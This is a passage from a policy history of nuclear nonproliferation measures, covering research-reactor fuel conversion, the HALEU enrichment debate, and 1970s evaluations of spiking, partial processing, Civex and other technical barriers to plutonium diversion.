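Lowering the enrichment of a research reactor's fuel increases the plutonium it makes, up to about a gram for every megawatt-day of heat with natural uranium. The department's longer-term aim was an average enrichment of 3 to 20 percent for widely used reactors, to stay as far as possible from both weapons-usable uranium and high plutonium production. Conversion to lower-enriched fuel would not have reduced the risk from CIRUS, the source of most of the plutonium for India's 1974 test, because it already ran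 on natural uranium.

Many of the early conversions used fuels based on uranium silicide, a uranium-silicon compound that American regulators approved in 1988. These fuels were not dense enough for every reactor. NNSA, the agency within the Department of Energy that now runs the programme, explains in *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* that many of the remaining reactors have unusual designs and performance needs that no approved low-enriched fuel can meet. The leading candidate fuel for the most demanding reactors is an alloy of uranium and molybdenum.

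The recent conversion of Kyoto University's critical assembly, which has three cores, gives an idea of the effort involved. One core switched to silicide fuel in 2024, but the other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. South Korea turned the alloy into powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome pressed it and clad it in aluminium to make hundreds of units. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) calls the collaboration a decade-long effort.

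### How many converted, and who has not

The latest count, from the title of that announcement, is 111 reactors converted or confirmed as shut down since 1978. The figure probably includes a few plants that make medical isotopes, because an earlier NNSA count of 109 consisted of 104 research reactors and five such plants.

It also mixes two different outcomes, conversion and closure. Argonne National Laboratory had helped to convert 69 research reactors and one isotope plant by 2022. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* gives IAEA figures that look older than the NNSA's total: 71 conversions, 28 shutdowns and 72 reactors still using highly enriched uranium. More than a quarter of the successes in the IAEA's count were therefore reactors that closed. Closing a reactor removes the material just as well as converting it, but doesn't show that the new fuels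 work.

The reactors not yet converted include some of the most capable. The United States started the programme but has not finished converting its own reactors. Nuclear Engineering International lists six American reactors waiting for uranium-molybdenum fuel, including those at Idaho and Oak Ridge national laboratories, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the National Bureau of Standards in Maryland.

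Several foreign hold-outs moved forward in 2026, though none of these steps was a completed conversion:

- In Kazakhstan, engineers working on the IGR reactor had made experimental low-enriched fuel assemblies and full-size graphite blocks containing low-enriched uranium, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).
- In Belgium, the operator of the BR2 reactor submitted a safety assessment to regulators for permission to use lower-enriched fuel, as gHale (2026), in *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*, reported.
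- In Germany, Framatome made the first test plates for the FRM II reactor in Munich, using depleted uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026).

Russia is the largest hold-out. It had more than 40 percent of the world's research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium when the U.S. National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, reviewed the programme in *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). According to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the review, the obstacles there were not technical. Nearly all the reactors outside Russia that used Russian fuel had already converted.

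### Why this measure succeeded

Owners gave up little by converting their reactors. The reactors kept running, in most cases with nearly the same performance, and the American government paid for much of the fuel development. No country's energy policy depended on highly enriched research fuel the way French and Japanese plans depended on plutonium. The work has gone on for almost fifty years, so the total cost was not small, but the people who had to agree to conversion did not bear most of it.

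Many owners also had reasons to want the change. The U.S. Department of Energy expected operators to like low-enriched fuel because it would allow lighter security at sites where researchers need to come and go fairly freely. Where operators feared for their experiments, or a government had other priorities, conversion was slow or did not happen. Argonne National Laboratory quotes John Stevens, who manages the programme there, as saying that his team aimed to be "ready on the technical side when the political moment comes".

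The third reason was that the supplier could insist on conversion. The United States had provided much of the highly enriched fuel used outside the Soviet bloc, and operators needed more every few years. In 1992, Congress passed the Schumer Amendment, which allowed further exports of this fuel only to operators that had no suitable low-enriched fuel available and had agreed to convert once there was one. FRM II shows the limits of this pressure. Its builders designed it for highly enriched uranium despite American objections, found the fuel elsewhere and started it up in 2004, 26 years after the programme began.

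Co-processing was cheap too, but conversion has the further advantage of being harder to undo. A co-processing plant can itself separate plutonium, so its owner can remove the protection, whereas the owner of a converted reactor would need an enrichment plant to turn the fuel back into highly enriched uranium. The National Academies described the aim as making it so much harder to build a bomb that perhaps only states could manage it. They also preferred removing the material to guarding it, since guards may fail or leave.

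### Is just under 20 percent low enough?

Converted reactors often use uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, as close to the 20 percent limit as is practical, to minimize the amount of uranium-238 that has to fit in the core. Uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent is called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Until recently, civilian reactors used modest amounts of it, mostly for research. Developers of small advanced power reactors now want it by the tonne, because a more enriched core can be smaller and run longer between refuellings.

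In June 2024, Kemp, Lyman, Deinert and colleagues challenged the 20 percent limit in a *Science* article, *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU). Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, was one of the five authors. They argued that HALEU could be used in a weapon without further enrichment, in the quantities that some of the new reactors would hold, and proposed keeping power-reactor fuel below about 10 to 12 percent. If they are right, low-enriched uranium near the top of the range doesn't need further enrichment to be usable in a weapon, as is usually assumed of all low-enriched uranium.

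A less disputed concern is that a government with a stock of HALEU and its own centrifuges would get to highly enriched uranium much faster than one starting with ordinary reactor fuel. Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20 percent.

Supporters of the new reactors reply that the 20 percent limit has served for decades, that a weapon made from material below it would be impractically heavy, and that regulators can require stronger security for HALEU than for ordinary fuel. Outsiders cannot easily settle whether such a weapon would be practical, because the decisive calculations are secret. In 1980, the U.S. Department of Energy likewise gave its conclusions about which materials were usable in weapons but withheld the details behind them.

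The critics have a good point about quantity. A percentage limit doesn't depend on how much material there is, so a limit that was reasonable for a university reactor may not be reasonable for a power reactor with several tonnes of material in its core. The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 380 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. Few research reactors use that much in a year, but a single power reactor could hold many times as much.

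Despite the dispute, the American government was supplying the fuel by 2026. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reported a third round of allocations in July, for a small reactor that Radiant Industries is building for the U.S. Air Force and for a nuclear-powered NASA mission to Mars. The conversion programme is now part of this expansion too, as NNSA expects the converted Kyoto assembly to provide data for designing new HALEU reactors.

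## Making the material hard to handle or the plant hard to misuse

Diluting plutonium with uranium does not stop people from handling it. Several proposals would have restored some of the radiation that reprocessing removes, so that recycled fuel would be nearly as hard to steal or process as spent fuel. Others would have changed the plant instead, to make it harder to misuse.

Four of the ten measures on Hanrahan's list belong here:

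- **Spiking:** the operator adds a strongly radioactive substance, such as cobalt-60, to the recovered plutonium and uranium.
- **Partial processing:** the plant deliberately leaves some fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, in the plutonium.
- **Pre-irradiation:** the factory makes ordinary fuel, and a special reactor then runs it briefly so that it is radioactive before it leaves the site.
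- **Physical barriers:** designers lay out the plant so that people cannot easily reach the plutonium or alter the equipment.

NASAP also looked at active-use denial, which means equipment that shuts down or disables a plant when someone tries to misuse it.

### How much radiation, and for how long

The U.S. Department of Energy judged that radiation of 10 to 100 rems per hour, measured one metre from the material, would force a government that wanted tens of weapons a year to process the material in a separate shielded plant. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and about half of people who receive 400 to 500 rems in a short time die without treatment. Spent fuel still gives off 10 to 100 rems per hour 100 to 150 years after it leaves the reactor, so the target was low compared with the radiation from recently discharged fuel.

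That target concerned processing the material, and stopping someone from carrying it away takes more radiation. At 100 rems per hour, a person standing a metre away would need four or five hours to receive a dose that is often fatal. In *Reprocessing and Fuel Fabrication Systems*, a paper written for the department during NASAP, Field and Tooper (1978) suggested about 1,000 rems per hour for a complete fuel assembly, which would deliver such a dose in half an hour. They wanted the radiation to last at least one year and preferably two, to cover shipping and storage before the fuel went into a reactor.

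The radiation fades, though, at a rate that depends on the method. The fission products that were practical for partial processing have half-lives of about a year, so about 3 percent of their original radiation would remain after five years. About half would remain with cobalt-60, which has a half-life of about five years. The department thought partial processing would protect stored fuel for less than about five years. It would also work only with spent fuel fresh from the reactor, because these fission products have largely decayed in older fuel. The radiation from pre-irradiated fuel fades quickly too. Field and Tooper calculated that even ten days of irradiation at full power would barely meet their standard for one year.

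A country that ordered its recycled fuel early, or whose reactor start-up slipped by a few years, could therefore be left with a stock of fuel that had lost most of its protection. Spent fuel also loses its protection, but over a longer period. Edwin Lyman of the Nuclear Control Institute noted this eventual loss in a 2001 paper, summarised in *A Digest of Nonproliferation Literature* (Duggan, 2006), and asked whether the world needed energy systems that people had to keep "as dangerous as possible".

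### What it would cost

This table gives the U.S. Department of Energy's estimates for recycling in light-water reactors and its judgement of how each measure would affect IAEA inspection.

| Measure | Added cost (cents per kilowatt-hour) | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 0.03–0.06 | Degraded |
| Partial processing | 0.03–0.06 | Degraded |
| Pre-irradiation | 0.09–0.15 | Little or none |
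| Physical barriers | No estimate | Enhanced |
| Active-use denial | Similar to spiking | Little or none |

Spiking or partial processing would add 2 to 4 percent to the cost of nuclear electricity, or roughly $2 million to $4 million a year for a large reactor. Most of this would pay for running the later stages of reprocessing and the whole fuel factory by remote control behind shielding. Some would pay for heavier transport containers and changes at the reactor, where staff normally handle fresh fuel with little shielding. Developing spiking technology would cost another $275 million to more than $430 million.

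Pre-irradiation would add 6 to 10 percent to costs, mainly to pay for the special reactor. That would probably cancel the savings from recycling, which Moniz and Neff thought would be a few percent at best. Field and Tooper thought that recycling spiked fuel in light-water reactors might also not be worth the effort until uranium became much more expensive, and that qualifying the fuel would take years of reactor tests.

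Cost mattered less to a government that wanted plutonium for security of supply, and breeder programmes were already expensive. But the added cost meant that no one could defend recycling as cheap while also promising to make it safe this way.

### What radiation does against a government

Unlike co-processing, a radiation barrier offers some protection in a country that has reactors but no reprocessing plant. If the country's recycled fuel is strongly radioactive, its government would need a shielded, remotely operated plant to extract the plutonium.

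The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that designing, building and testing such a plant would take up to twice as long as one for material that is not radioactive, which could delay a weapon by many months. During that time, other countries might notice the construction and respond. Once the plant was running, the radiation would slow plutonium recovery only slightly. The National Academies similarly said that the radioactivity of spent fuel is a formidable hazard "but does not prevent chemical separation".

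The barrier is much weaker in a country with its own reprocessing plant. An operator who has been adding cobalt can stop. The department thought the owner of a plant with any of these features could readily change how it ran to produce clean plutonium, with little or no need for a secret plant elsewhere. It expected only marginal improvement in such a country, particularly if the government took over openly.

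Pre-irradiation also doesn't protect the plutonium during reprocessing and fuel manufacture, because the plutonium becomes highly radioactive only in the finished fuel. A government or a thief with access to the plant could take it before then. The department therefore wanted reprocessing, fuel manufacture and irradiation on one secure site. Field and Tooper noted that pre-irradiation, and methods that attach a radioactive source to finished fuel, depend on international control of what happens in the plant. If a country accepted that control, much of the protection would come from the control itself.

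The department had few doubts that radiation would be a substantial obstacle to thieves. It would be most useful during transport, when the material is away from the plant's defences. Whether it was worth using for that purpose depended on the cost, the added radiation exposure for workers and the public, and the effect on inspection.

### The Civex proposal

Partial processing had an advantage over spiking because there was no additive to leave out, and a plant designed to purify plutonium only partly might be hard to convert to full purification. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for American electricity companies, based its 1978 Civex proposal on this idea. Chauncey Starr, who represented the institute on NASAP's outside review panel, was one of Civex's main promoters.

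The Heritage Foundation's *CIVEX Fuel Cycle* (1978), a policy paper by Milton Copulos, makes the case for it. The plant would keep about four parts uranium to one part plutonium throughout and leave some fission products in the mixture. At every stage the material would sit behind at least four feet of concrete, and anyone who handled it directly would die within minutes. Copulos argued that this would make theft "virtually impossible", and pointed to an experimental breeder reactor in Idaho where operators had recycled the fuel entirely by remote control and even changed the light bulbs that way.

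Civex suited breeders much better than ordinary light-water reactors because it left fission products in the fuel. These absorb neutrons and interfere with a light-water reactor, but a breeder tolerates them. The proposal was therefore partly an attempt to save the breeder from Carter's objections, and Copulos presented it as a way to run an industry on plutonium without the danger of weapons.

He did not claim that Civex would stop a government determined to build a bomb, since many countries could build a plant for that purpose. Civex would prevent sudden diversion, in which a government with a commercial plant decides to use its output for weapons and has the material almost at once. The Heritage Foundation paper held that a Civex plant could not be converted this way, because it would lack the space and equipment for further purification and years of operation would leave the building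 too contaminated to alter easily. Someone who stole or diverted the fuel would still need an ordinary reprocessing plant to purify it, and anyone who had one would have no reason to take Civex fuel.

This is a stronger argument than the one for spiking, and the U.S. Department of Energy accepted part of it. The Department thought partial processing might be somewhat harder to undo. But it did not accept that the plant would be impossible to convert, and it said the value of partial processing depended on how easily the owner could modify the plant to produce pure plutonium. Nobody had built such a plant at the time, and no commercial Civex plant followed, so this has never been tested in practice.

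Copulos's claim that a weapon needs almost pure plutonium was weaker. A mixture of four parts uranium to one part plutonium is 20 percent plutonium, as much as the breeder fuel that the department considered usable, at least in theory, without separation. If the department was right, Civex fuel was protected mainly by its radiation, which would fade, and much less by the uranium.

The proposal also came late. By the paper's count, six countries already had working reprocessing plants of the ordinary kind, and another fifteen could build one. The department warned that measures designed into a new plant could not easily be added to an existing one. Civex might have made a future plant safer, but only if the country building it accepted a less familiar and less flexible process than other countries already had.

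### How radiation gets in the inspectors' way

The most awkward objection to radiation barriers was that they could make cheating harder to detect. IAEA inspectors rely heavily on material accounting. They measure how much plutonium enters a plant, how much leaves and how much remains inside, and look for a shortfall.

Accounting is difficult in a large plant even without added radiation, because a small percentage error amounts to a lot of plutonium. A plant that reprocessed 1,000 tonnes of light-water reactor fuel a year would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1 percent measurement error would be about 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as significant. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the IAEA had already concluded that existing accounting was inadequate for the large reprocessing plants countries were planning.

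Spiking and partial processing would make this worse. Inspectors often measure plutonium by detecting the weak radiation it gives off, which a much stronger source can mask. They also could not approach the material, so they would have to take and analyse samples behind shielding. In an ordinary reprocessing plant, these problems are worst at the front end, where the spent fuel comes in. A radiation barrier would extend them through the rest of the plant and into the fuel factory. The department expected that most of the accounting methods developed over years of intensive research would become ineffective.

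This objection applies mainly to accounting. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and detectors to check that nobody has moved material without their knowledge. The department thought that radiation might make this surveillance easier, because a strongly radioactive container is difficult to carry past a detector unnoticed. Pre-irradiation would barely affect inspection inside the plant, because the plutonium there would still be clean. Field and Tooper, however, thought that all spiking techniques would seriously complicate fuel inspection and accounting. No commercial plant had worked with spiked plutonium, so these were engineers' forecasts.

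Spiking could therefore make secret diversion either easier or harder to detect. If a government quietly removed spiked material, the loss would be less likely to show up in the plant's accounts, but the government would then need a shielded plant to process the material, and other countries might find that plant. The department recognised both effects without working out which was larger. That probably depends on the country, because a hidden plant is easier to find in a small country with no nuclear industry than in a large one with many nuclear sites.

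The quality of the accounts hardly matters in an open takeover, because the government is no longer hiding anything. The conflict is most serious when a country has its own reprocessing plant and wants to cheat secretly. The radiation is only a small technical obstacle for the owner, but it prevents inspectors from making many of their measurements. A measure that protects against thieves could therefore make such a government less likely to be caught.

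### Barriers and switches in the plant

Physical barriers, which the U.S. Department of Energy called passive measures, avoid this conflict. They range from self-locking doors to layouts that keep people away from sensitive equipment. A designer could also put the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory in one building, so that plutonium never had to travel between them. Other features could make any attempt to alter the process obvious to inspectors. The department expected such features to improve inspection.

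The evaluation could conclude little about how well barriers would work, because that depends on the details of a particular plant. They would be cheapest in a new plant, where they could be designed along with the other security arrangements. Adding them to an existing plant would probably be too expensive. Like other measures built into a plant, barriers are limited against the government that owns it, which can bring in tools and workers to get past them and only has to keep inspectors out.

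Active-use denial was discussed as a way to interfere with a host country's seizure of a multinational fuel centre, a plant that several countries would own together on the territory of one of them. An international inspection organisation would use automatic or remotely controlled systems to close off critical areas, shut down equipment or disable the controls. Similar systems could protect vehicles carrying plutonium.

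The department saw obvious advantages in active-use denial against an armed group, which would have little time to get around the system before help arrived. But it thought the system would offer little protection if the plant's own operators took over openly, because they would know the equipment well and could work on repairs for as long as the rest of the world let them.

Operators also had reason to dislike active-use denial, because it could close their plant without their consent. A country that feared losing its fuel supply for political reasons was unlikely to want foreigners to be able to shut down its plant. The systems would be easiest to introduce in a centre whose members trusted one another, where the danger of a seizure was already low. Active-use denial was estimated to cost about the same as spiking, but the estimate assumed that suitable controls already existed and left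 out the cost of accidental shutdowns.

### Is power-reactor plutonium unfit for weapons?

All these measures would be unnecessary if the plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel were useless in weapons. It does differ from military plutonium. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium consists of isotopes such as plutonium-240 and plutonium-238, which give off more radiation and heat. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7 percent plutonium-240, while power-reactor plutonium usually contains more than 20 percent.

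Hanrahan reports that the evaluation called commercial plutonium an "unattractive route" to weapons. This is compatible with the American statement that it can be used for them. A government choosing between commercial and weapons-grade plutonium would prefer weapons-grade, but one that already had separated commercial plutonium and wanted a weapon quickly might use what it had.

Some people hoped to make plutonium less suitable for weapons. Adding plutonium-238 was attractive because, unlike cobalt or fission products, it is the same element as the material it protects, so chemistry cannot remove it. The U.S. Department of Energy rejected the idea as a solution, concluding that neither increasing the neutrons given off by plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 nor adding plutonium-238 would preclude their use in weapons. It withheld its reasoning because publishing it would have revealed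 details of weapon design.

That secrecy left room for doubt, and so did the best-known public evidence. In 1977 the American government disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a device made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium. In a 2002 article that Duggan summarises, Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that under later definitions the plutonium was fuel-grade, an intermediate kind that he agreed was dangerous. The American government has not published the plutonium's exact composition.

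Pellaud wanted governments to sort plutonium into three grades by its share of plutonium-240: below 17 percent, from 17 to 30 percent, and above 30 percent. He considered the two grades with more plutonium-240 unusable in weapons for all practical purposes, and argued that protecting them less would free resources to protect the first grade better. He thought recycling would help because a second pass through a reactor leaves plutonium with so much of the unwanted isotopes that it is useless even for a crude explosive. At the time, he was president of the Swiss Association for Atomic Energy, an industry body with an interest in recycling.

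His point about the 1962 test is fair, but the department's conclusion also drew on its knowledge of weapon design, so it would still hold if the test had used better plutonium than the label suggested. His case for recycling also leaves out what happens before plutonium can go through a reactor again. Someone has to separate it, store it and make it into fuel, and it is easiest to steal or divert during those stages.

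Pellaud accepted that terrorists with reactor-grade plutonium might manage an unreliable explosion of about one kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT), and Duggan took him to consider this an acceptable risk. The 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut was probably no larger, and it killed more than 200 people and wrecked much of the city without releasing any nuclear radiation. If governments relax protection and are wrong, the consequences are far worse than if they keep it unnecessarily.

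Officials have continued to agree with the department. Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA, wrote in 1990 that there was no debate about this within the agency's safeguards department, which Pellaud later ran. The American government restated its position in 1997, when it was deciding what to do with surplus military plutonium. The IAEA's inspection rules still count 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, whether it comes from a power reactor or a weapons programme. The exception is plutonium containing at least 80 percent plutonium-238, which engineers use to power spacecraft. The plutonium in power reactors' spent fuel contains a far smaller share of that isotope.

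## The verdict: strong against theft, weak against governments

The participants concluded that technical measures greatly reduce the risk of theft but have only a limited effect on a government that wants nuclear weapons. Hanrahan, summarising the overview for the American nuclear regulators, called the measures' influence on theft "powerful".

### Three accounts of the verdict

According to Hanrahan, the participants judged safeguards more important than technical measures. They also thought institutional measures, such as having several countries own a plant together, were "potentially more important" than technical ones.

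The Commission of the European Communities left out Hanrahan's "potentially" when it ranked the measures by importance and effectiveness, with institutional measures first, better safeguards second and technical measures third. Hanrahan's wording was safer, because most of the institutions existed only as proposals. The Commission itself reported that participants had warned that multinational plants would be difficult to set up and might spread sensitive technology.

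The Commission also reported that preventing theft "is and should remain primarily" a national responsibility. Technical measures were therefore most useful against theft, which each government expected to handle itself, and least useful against governments acquiring nuclear weapons, the problem that had brought 66 countries together.

The closing communiqué omits both the ranking of measures and the distinction between thieves and governments. In the text that Skjoldebrand reproduces, the delegates listed technical, legal and institutional measures and possible developments in safeguards without ranking them, and declared that effective measures could minimise the danger of proliferation. Someone who read only the communiqué would not learn that the evaluation had found technical measures weak against governments.

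The Commission of the European Communities reported that a government's decision to acquire nuclear weapons is essentially political, and that civilian nuclear power is neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make them. It also reported that every fuel cycle carries some risk, but that none is in itself incompatible with non-proliferation. The participants identified the sensitive points in the fuel cycle, including enrichment, reprocessing and fresh fuel that contains plutonium, but they thought any ranking of these points by risk would be arbitrary.

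The participants still ranked the stages of the fuel cycle a little. Hanrahan reports that they considered fuel inside an operating reactor a smaller concern than the rest of the cycle, and did not regard waste disposal as a sensitive step. Both judgements seem reasonable, and comparing reprocessing with the storage of spent fuel would probably have been no more arbitrary.

Governments drew different lessons from the same document. In November 1980, at the UN General Assembly's *53rd Plenary Meeting* (1980), Thomas Klestil of Austria said that nuclear programmes differ significantly in their proliferation risks, although no fuel cycle is truly resistant. Since there was no "technical fix", he wanted governments to strengthen the political incentives for giving up the weapons option. Austria had little to lose from this reading, because its voters had rejected the country's only nuclear power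 station two years earlier. In the same debate, Japan's delegate began with the communiqué's statement that nuclear energy should be widely available.

The evaluation's rules made it hard to criticise anyone's plans, so its consensus alone is not strong evidence. But people outside it reached a similar view of technical measures. Field and Tooper concluded in 1978 that co-processing and spiking offered only limited resistance to diversion, and that the best fuel cycle might depend more on institutions. *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a book from an October 1978 symposium held by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, argued that for many countries only political barriers remained.

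Farinelli, reviewing the evaluation's technical results, also expected the worthwhile measures to be institutional, but added that technical measures could make institutional ones more effective. This is missing from the Commission's ranking, which presents the two as alternatives.

### How NASAP rated each measure

The U.S. Department of Energy rated each measure separately against governments and against thieves. For governments, it distinguished between misusing plants and materials under IAEA safeguards and using unsafeguarded ones, such as a secret plant.

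The table shows how the department expected each measure to change the resistance of a closed fuel cycle. The measures in the last two rows are partly institutional. A fuel-service centre would put sensitive plants on one site. Fuel-management controls would govern how countries store and ship plutonium, for example by letting them ship it only as mixed oxide or finished fuel.

| Measure | Government using plants or materials outside safeguards | Government using safeguarded plants or materials | Thief or armed group |
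|---|---|---|---|
| Co-processing | Increased, depending on how easily the plant can be modified | Increased, with the same condition | Increased |
| Partial processing | Increased, depending on how easily the plant can be modified | Increased, with the same condition | Increased |
| Spiking | Increased, but perhaps not very effective if the country has a reprocessing plant | Increased, with the same caveat | Increased |
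| Pre-irradiation | Increased, but perhaps not very effective if the country has a reprocessing plant | Increased, with the same caveat | Increased |
| Physical barriers | Little or no change | Increased | Increased |
| Active-use denial | Not applicable | Increased | Increased |
| Fuel-service centres | Little or no change | Increased | Increased |
| Fuel-management controls | Increased, but perhaps not very effective if the country has a reprocessing plant | Increased, with the same caveat | Increased |

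The department also rated co-conversion, which it expected to increase resistance to theft but to make little or no difference to a government.

Most of the entries for governments are "increased", which is consistent with the verdict because the ratings show only the direction of the change. A delay of one week counts the same as a delay of many months. Five of the eight measures have a qualification against governments, while none has one against thieves.

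The qualifications are serious because they apply in countries with their own reprocessing plants, where most of the separated plutonium would be. The remaining measures protect a particular site, so a government can avoid them by processing its material somewhere else.

### Why the owner can get around a barrier

The reasoning behind the verdict has four steps:

1. The barrier is part of a plant, or of material, that the government controls.
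2. The government can remove the barrier by changing how the plant runs, or can process the material in another plant.
3. Either course takes time and money, but many governments have enough of both.
4. The barrier therefore delays a government that wants a weapon without preventing it from getting one.

The first step is different for a thief, because someone else controls the plant and is trying to get the material back.

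The U.S. Department of Energy reached the same conclusion about control. It thought changing plant design would work no better than mixing or radiation against the basic weakness, which was "national control of reprocessing and refabrication facilities".

This was an old idea. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan from 1946, had judged inspection of nationally owned plants inadequate and proposed that an international authority own the dangerous ones. Miller (2001) describes how excitement over Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, led most people to reassure themselves that the kind of safeguards the report had found inadequate could keep the risk down.

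How long a barrier delays a government depends on the material the government starts with. The department made these estimates for a government that wanted tens of weapons a year.

| Starting material | Time to prepare a separate plant | Cost of the plant | Time from diversion to usable material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | A few months | A few million dollars | Days or weeks |
| Mixed oxide | Up to twice as long | A few million dollars | About a week |
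| Spent fuel | One to two years | A few tens of millions of dollars | A few weeks |

Nearly all of the delay comes from preparing the plant, and once it is ready, even a government starting with spent fuel needs only weeks. A government could build the plant before diverting any material. Under the rules of the time, it normally had to tell the IAEA about a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, and a government that meant to cheat would not tell the IAEA at all. The amount of warning, a year or a few weeks, therefore depended largely on whether anyone noticed the construction.

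By these estimates, mixing plutonium with uranium adds a few months at most, while leaving it in spent fuel adds a year or more. The department also thought the preparations for separated plutonium would be hard to detect, which is another reason to leave the plutonium in the spent fuel.

The argument is weaker for a government that lacks the means to undo the barrier, such as one with a converted research reactor and no enrichment plant. The 66 participants ranged from the Soviet Union to Liberia, Niger and Panama. For countries like the last three, a barrier that took a shielded chemical plant to undo might have been much more than a limited obstacle, but they were also among the countries least likely to want a bomb. The governments that most worried Washington had more money, more scientists and more determination.

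The evaluation was also narrow in scope. According to the Commission of the European Communities, it assessed how far misuse of the fuel cycle would help a government carry out a political decision to build weapons. This assumes the government has already decided, which is when technical barriers are weakest.

Technical barriers may work better against a government that has not decided whether to build weapons. Moniz and Neff had worried that countries could drift towards a weapons capability through ordinary commercial choices. A barrier could interrupt that drift by requiring an expensive step with no civilian purpose. The U.S. Department of Energy took this possibility more seriously than the evaluation did. It agreed that the decision to acquire weapons is basically political, but wanted to make sure that nuclear power did not make that decision easy. If most governments that might build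 weapons are undecided, the evaluation probably undervalued technical measures.

### What a delay is worth

A delay is useful if somebody detects the attempt and can act before the government has a weapon. Detection was already difficult with separated plutonium. Inspectors are supposed to give "timely warning" of a diversion. Charles Van Doren, an assistant director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a conference in Bonn in May 1979 that this is especially hard when a plant's product is already in a form that can be used in weapons, because so little time is left for a warning. The conference papers are in DGAP's *Reconciling Energy Needs and Non-Proliferation* (1979).

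Co-processing could help by giving inspectors a warning sign to find, but only in a country that had already agreed to produce nothing but mixtures. The technical measure therefore depends on an institutional one.

North Korea shows that detection is not enough to stop a weapons programme. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. Other governments had 14 years to act before North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze plutonium production until late 2002, but it did not end the programme.

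Governments bargained for delay in the 2015 agreement with Iran. American officials estimated that the agreement's limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon from two or three months to about a year. The extra time depended on both sides keeping the agreement, and it disappeared after the United States left in 2018 and Iran then stopped observing the limits.

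Neither case involved co-processing or spiking, but both support the evaluation's priorities. Technical limits can provide time to act, but whether anyone uses that time depends on political decisions.

### Are all fuel cycles equally risky?

Some fuel cycles can be more dangerous than others even if none is proliferation-proof. A sufficiently determined government may be able to reach a weapon by any route, but some routes are still slower, more expensive or easier to detect. The evaluation's participants declined to rank the cycles because conditions would keep changing. They never formally concluded that the cycles were equally dangerous, but people who wanted to recycle plutonium could easily treat the lack of a ranking as that conclusion.

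The U.S. Department of Energy avoided the difficulty by stating its conditions. It compared the cycles as they would operate under the safeguards and institutions that already existed. On that basis, it found three weaknesses in recycling that the once-through cycle did not have:

- Plutonium would be in transit and in national plants in forms that were relatively easy to use for weapons.
- Reprocessing plants and fuel factories would handle large amounts of it, often in bulk, which would be hard to safeguard.
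- The plants would give people training and experience in extracting and handling plutonium.

Technical measures do least about the last of these. A country that runs a co-processing plant for ten years has a staff who know how to reprocess, whatever the plant produces. Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, criticises judging a fuel cycle only by its material, such as whether it contains pure plutonium or how radioactive it is. He thinks this misses most of the problem, so he also asks whether the system gives a country expertise, leaks technology or provides cover for weapons work.

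The evaluation's own findings also point to a difference between the cycles. According to Hanrahan, the participants thought present reactors on a once-through cycle could be adequately resistant, at least in the short and medium term, if safeguards covered the enrichment plants, fuel factories and spent fuel. They said countries would have to adopt the best technical, safeguards and institutional measures for reprocessing if that industry developed. The once-through arrangement was close to existing practice, while the measures for reprocessing were mostly not yet in place.

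The U.S. Department of Energy also conceded that, with enough improvements, it should be possible to avoid large differences between recycling and the once-through cycle. But it could not say how well a combination of measures would work, or whether countries would accept it, until governments had negotiated and tried it. So the two studies disagreed less about the distant future than their supporters suggested. The practical dispute was whether to separate plutonium before those improvements existed.

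### The case for reprocessing

Paulo Nogueira Batista made the case for reprocessing at the Bonn conference. He ran Brazil's state nuclear company, and Brazil had agreed in 1975 to buy reactors and fuel cycle technology, including reprocessing, from West Germany. In DGAP's collection of the conference papers, he argued that breeders could extract 60 to 70 times as much energy from uranium. He expected that without reprocessing, the world would run short of uranium for the reactors it would need after 2000. He added that uranium deposits were concentrated in even fewer places than oil.

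Batista was angrier about what he considered a broken bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons had accepted safeguards in the late 1950s, which limited their sovereignty. In the late 1960s they had promised not to acquire weapons, without receiving security guarantees or a commitment to disarmament. In return, they expected full access to civilian technology under safeguards. Ten years later, the suppliers were telling them that some of it was too dangerous to share. He found this difficult to accept while countries with nuclear weapons were producing more and more plutonium for their own arsenals, and he doubted that proliferation was their only concern.

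The complaint about unequal treatment was fair, and a technical study could not resolve it. But unequal treatment does not make separated plutonium safer. Brazil was an awkward example, because it had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not join until 1998. Its armed forces began a secret enrichment programme outside safeguards at about the time of Batista's speech.

The Commission of the European Communities made a milder version of the same case. It thought regions that imported uranium had good reason to use it as efficiently as possible, because supplies were uncertain. It also feared that suppliers would discriminate against particular technologies, such as recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors. It wanted the Community to defend every country's freedom to choose its technology, provided the country kept its non-proliferation promises. If no fuel cycle was incompatible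 with non-proliferation, outsiders had little basis for objecting to a country's choice.

### The American reply

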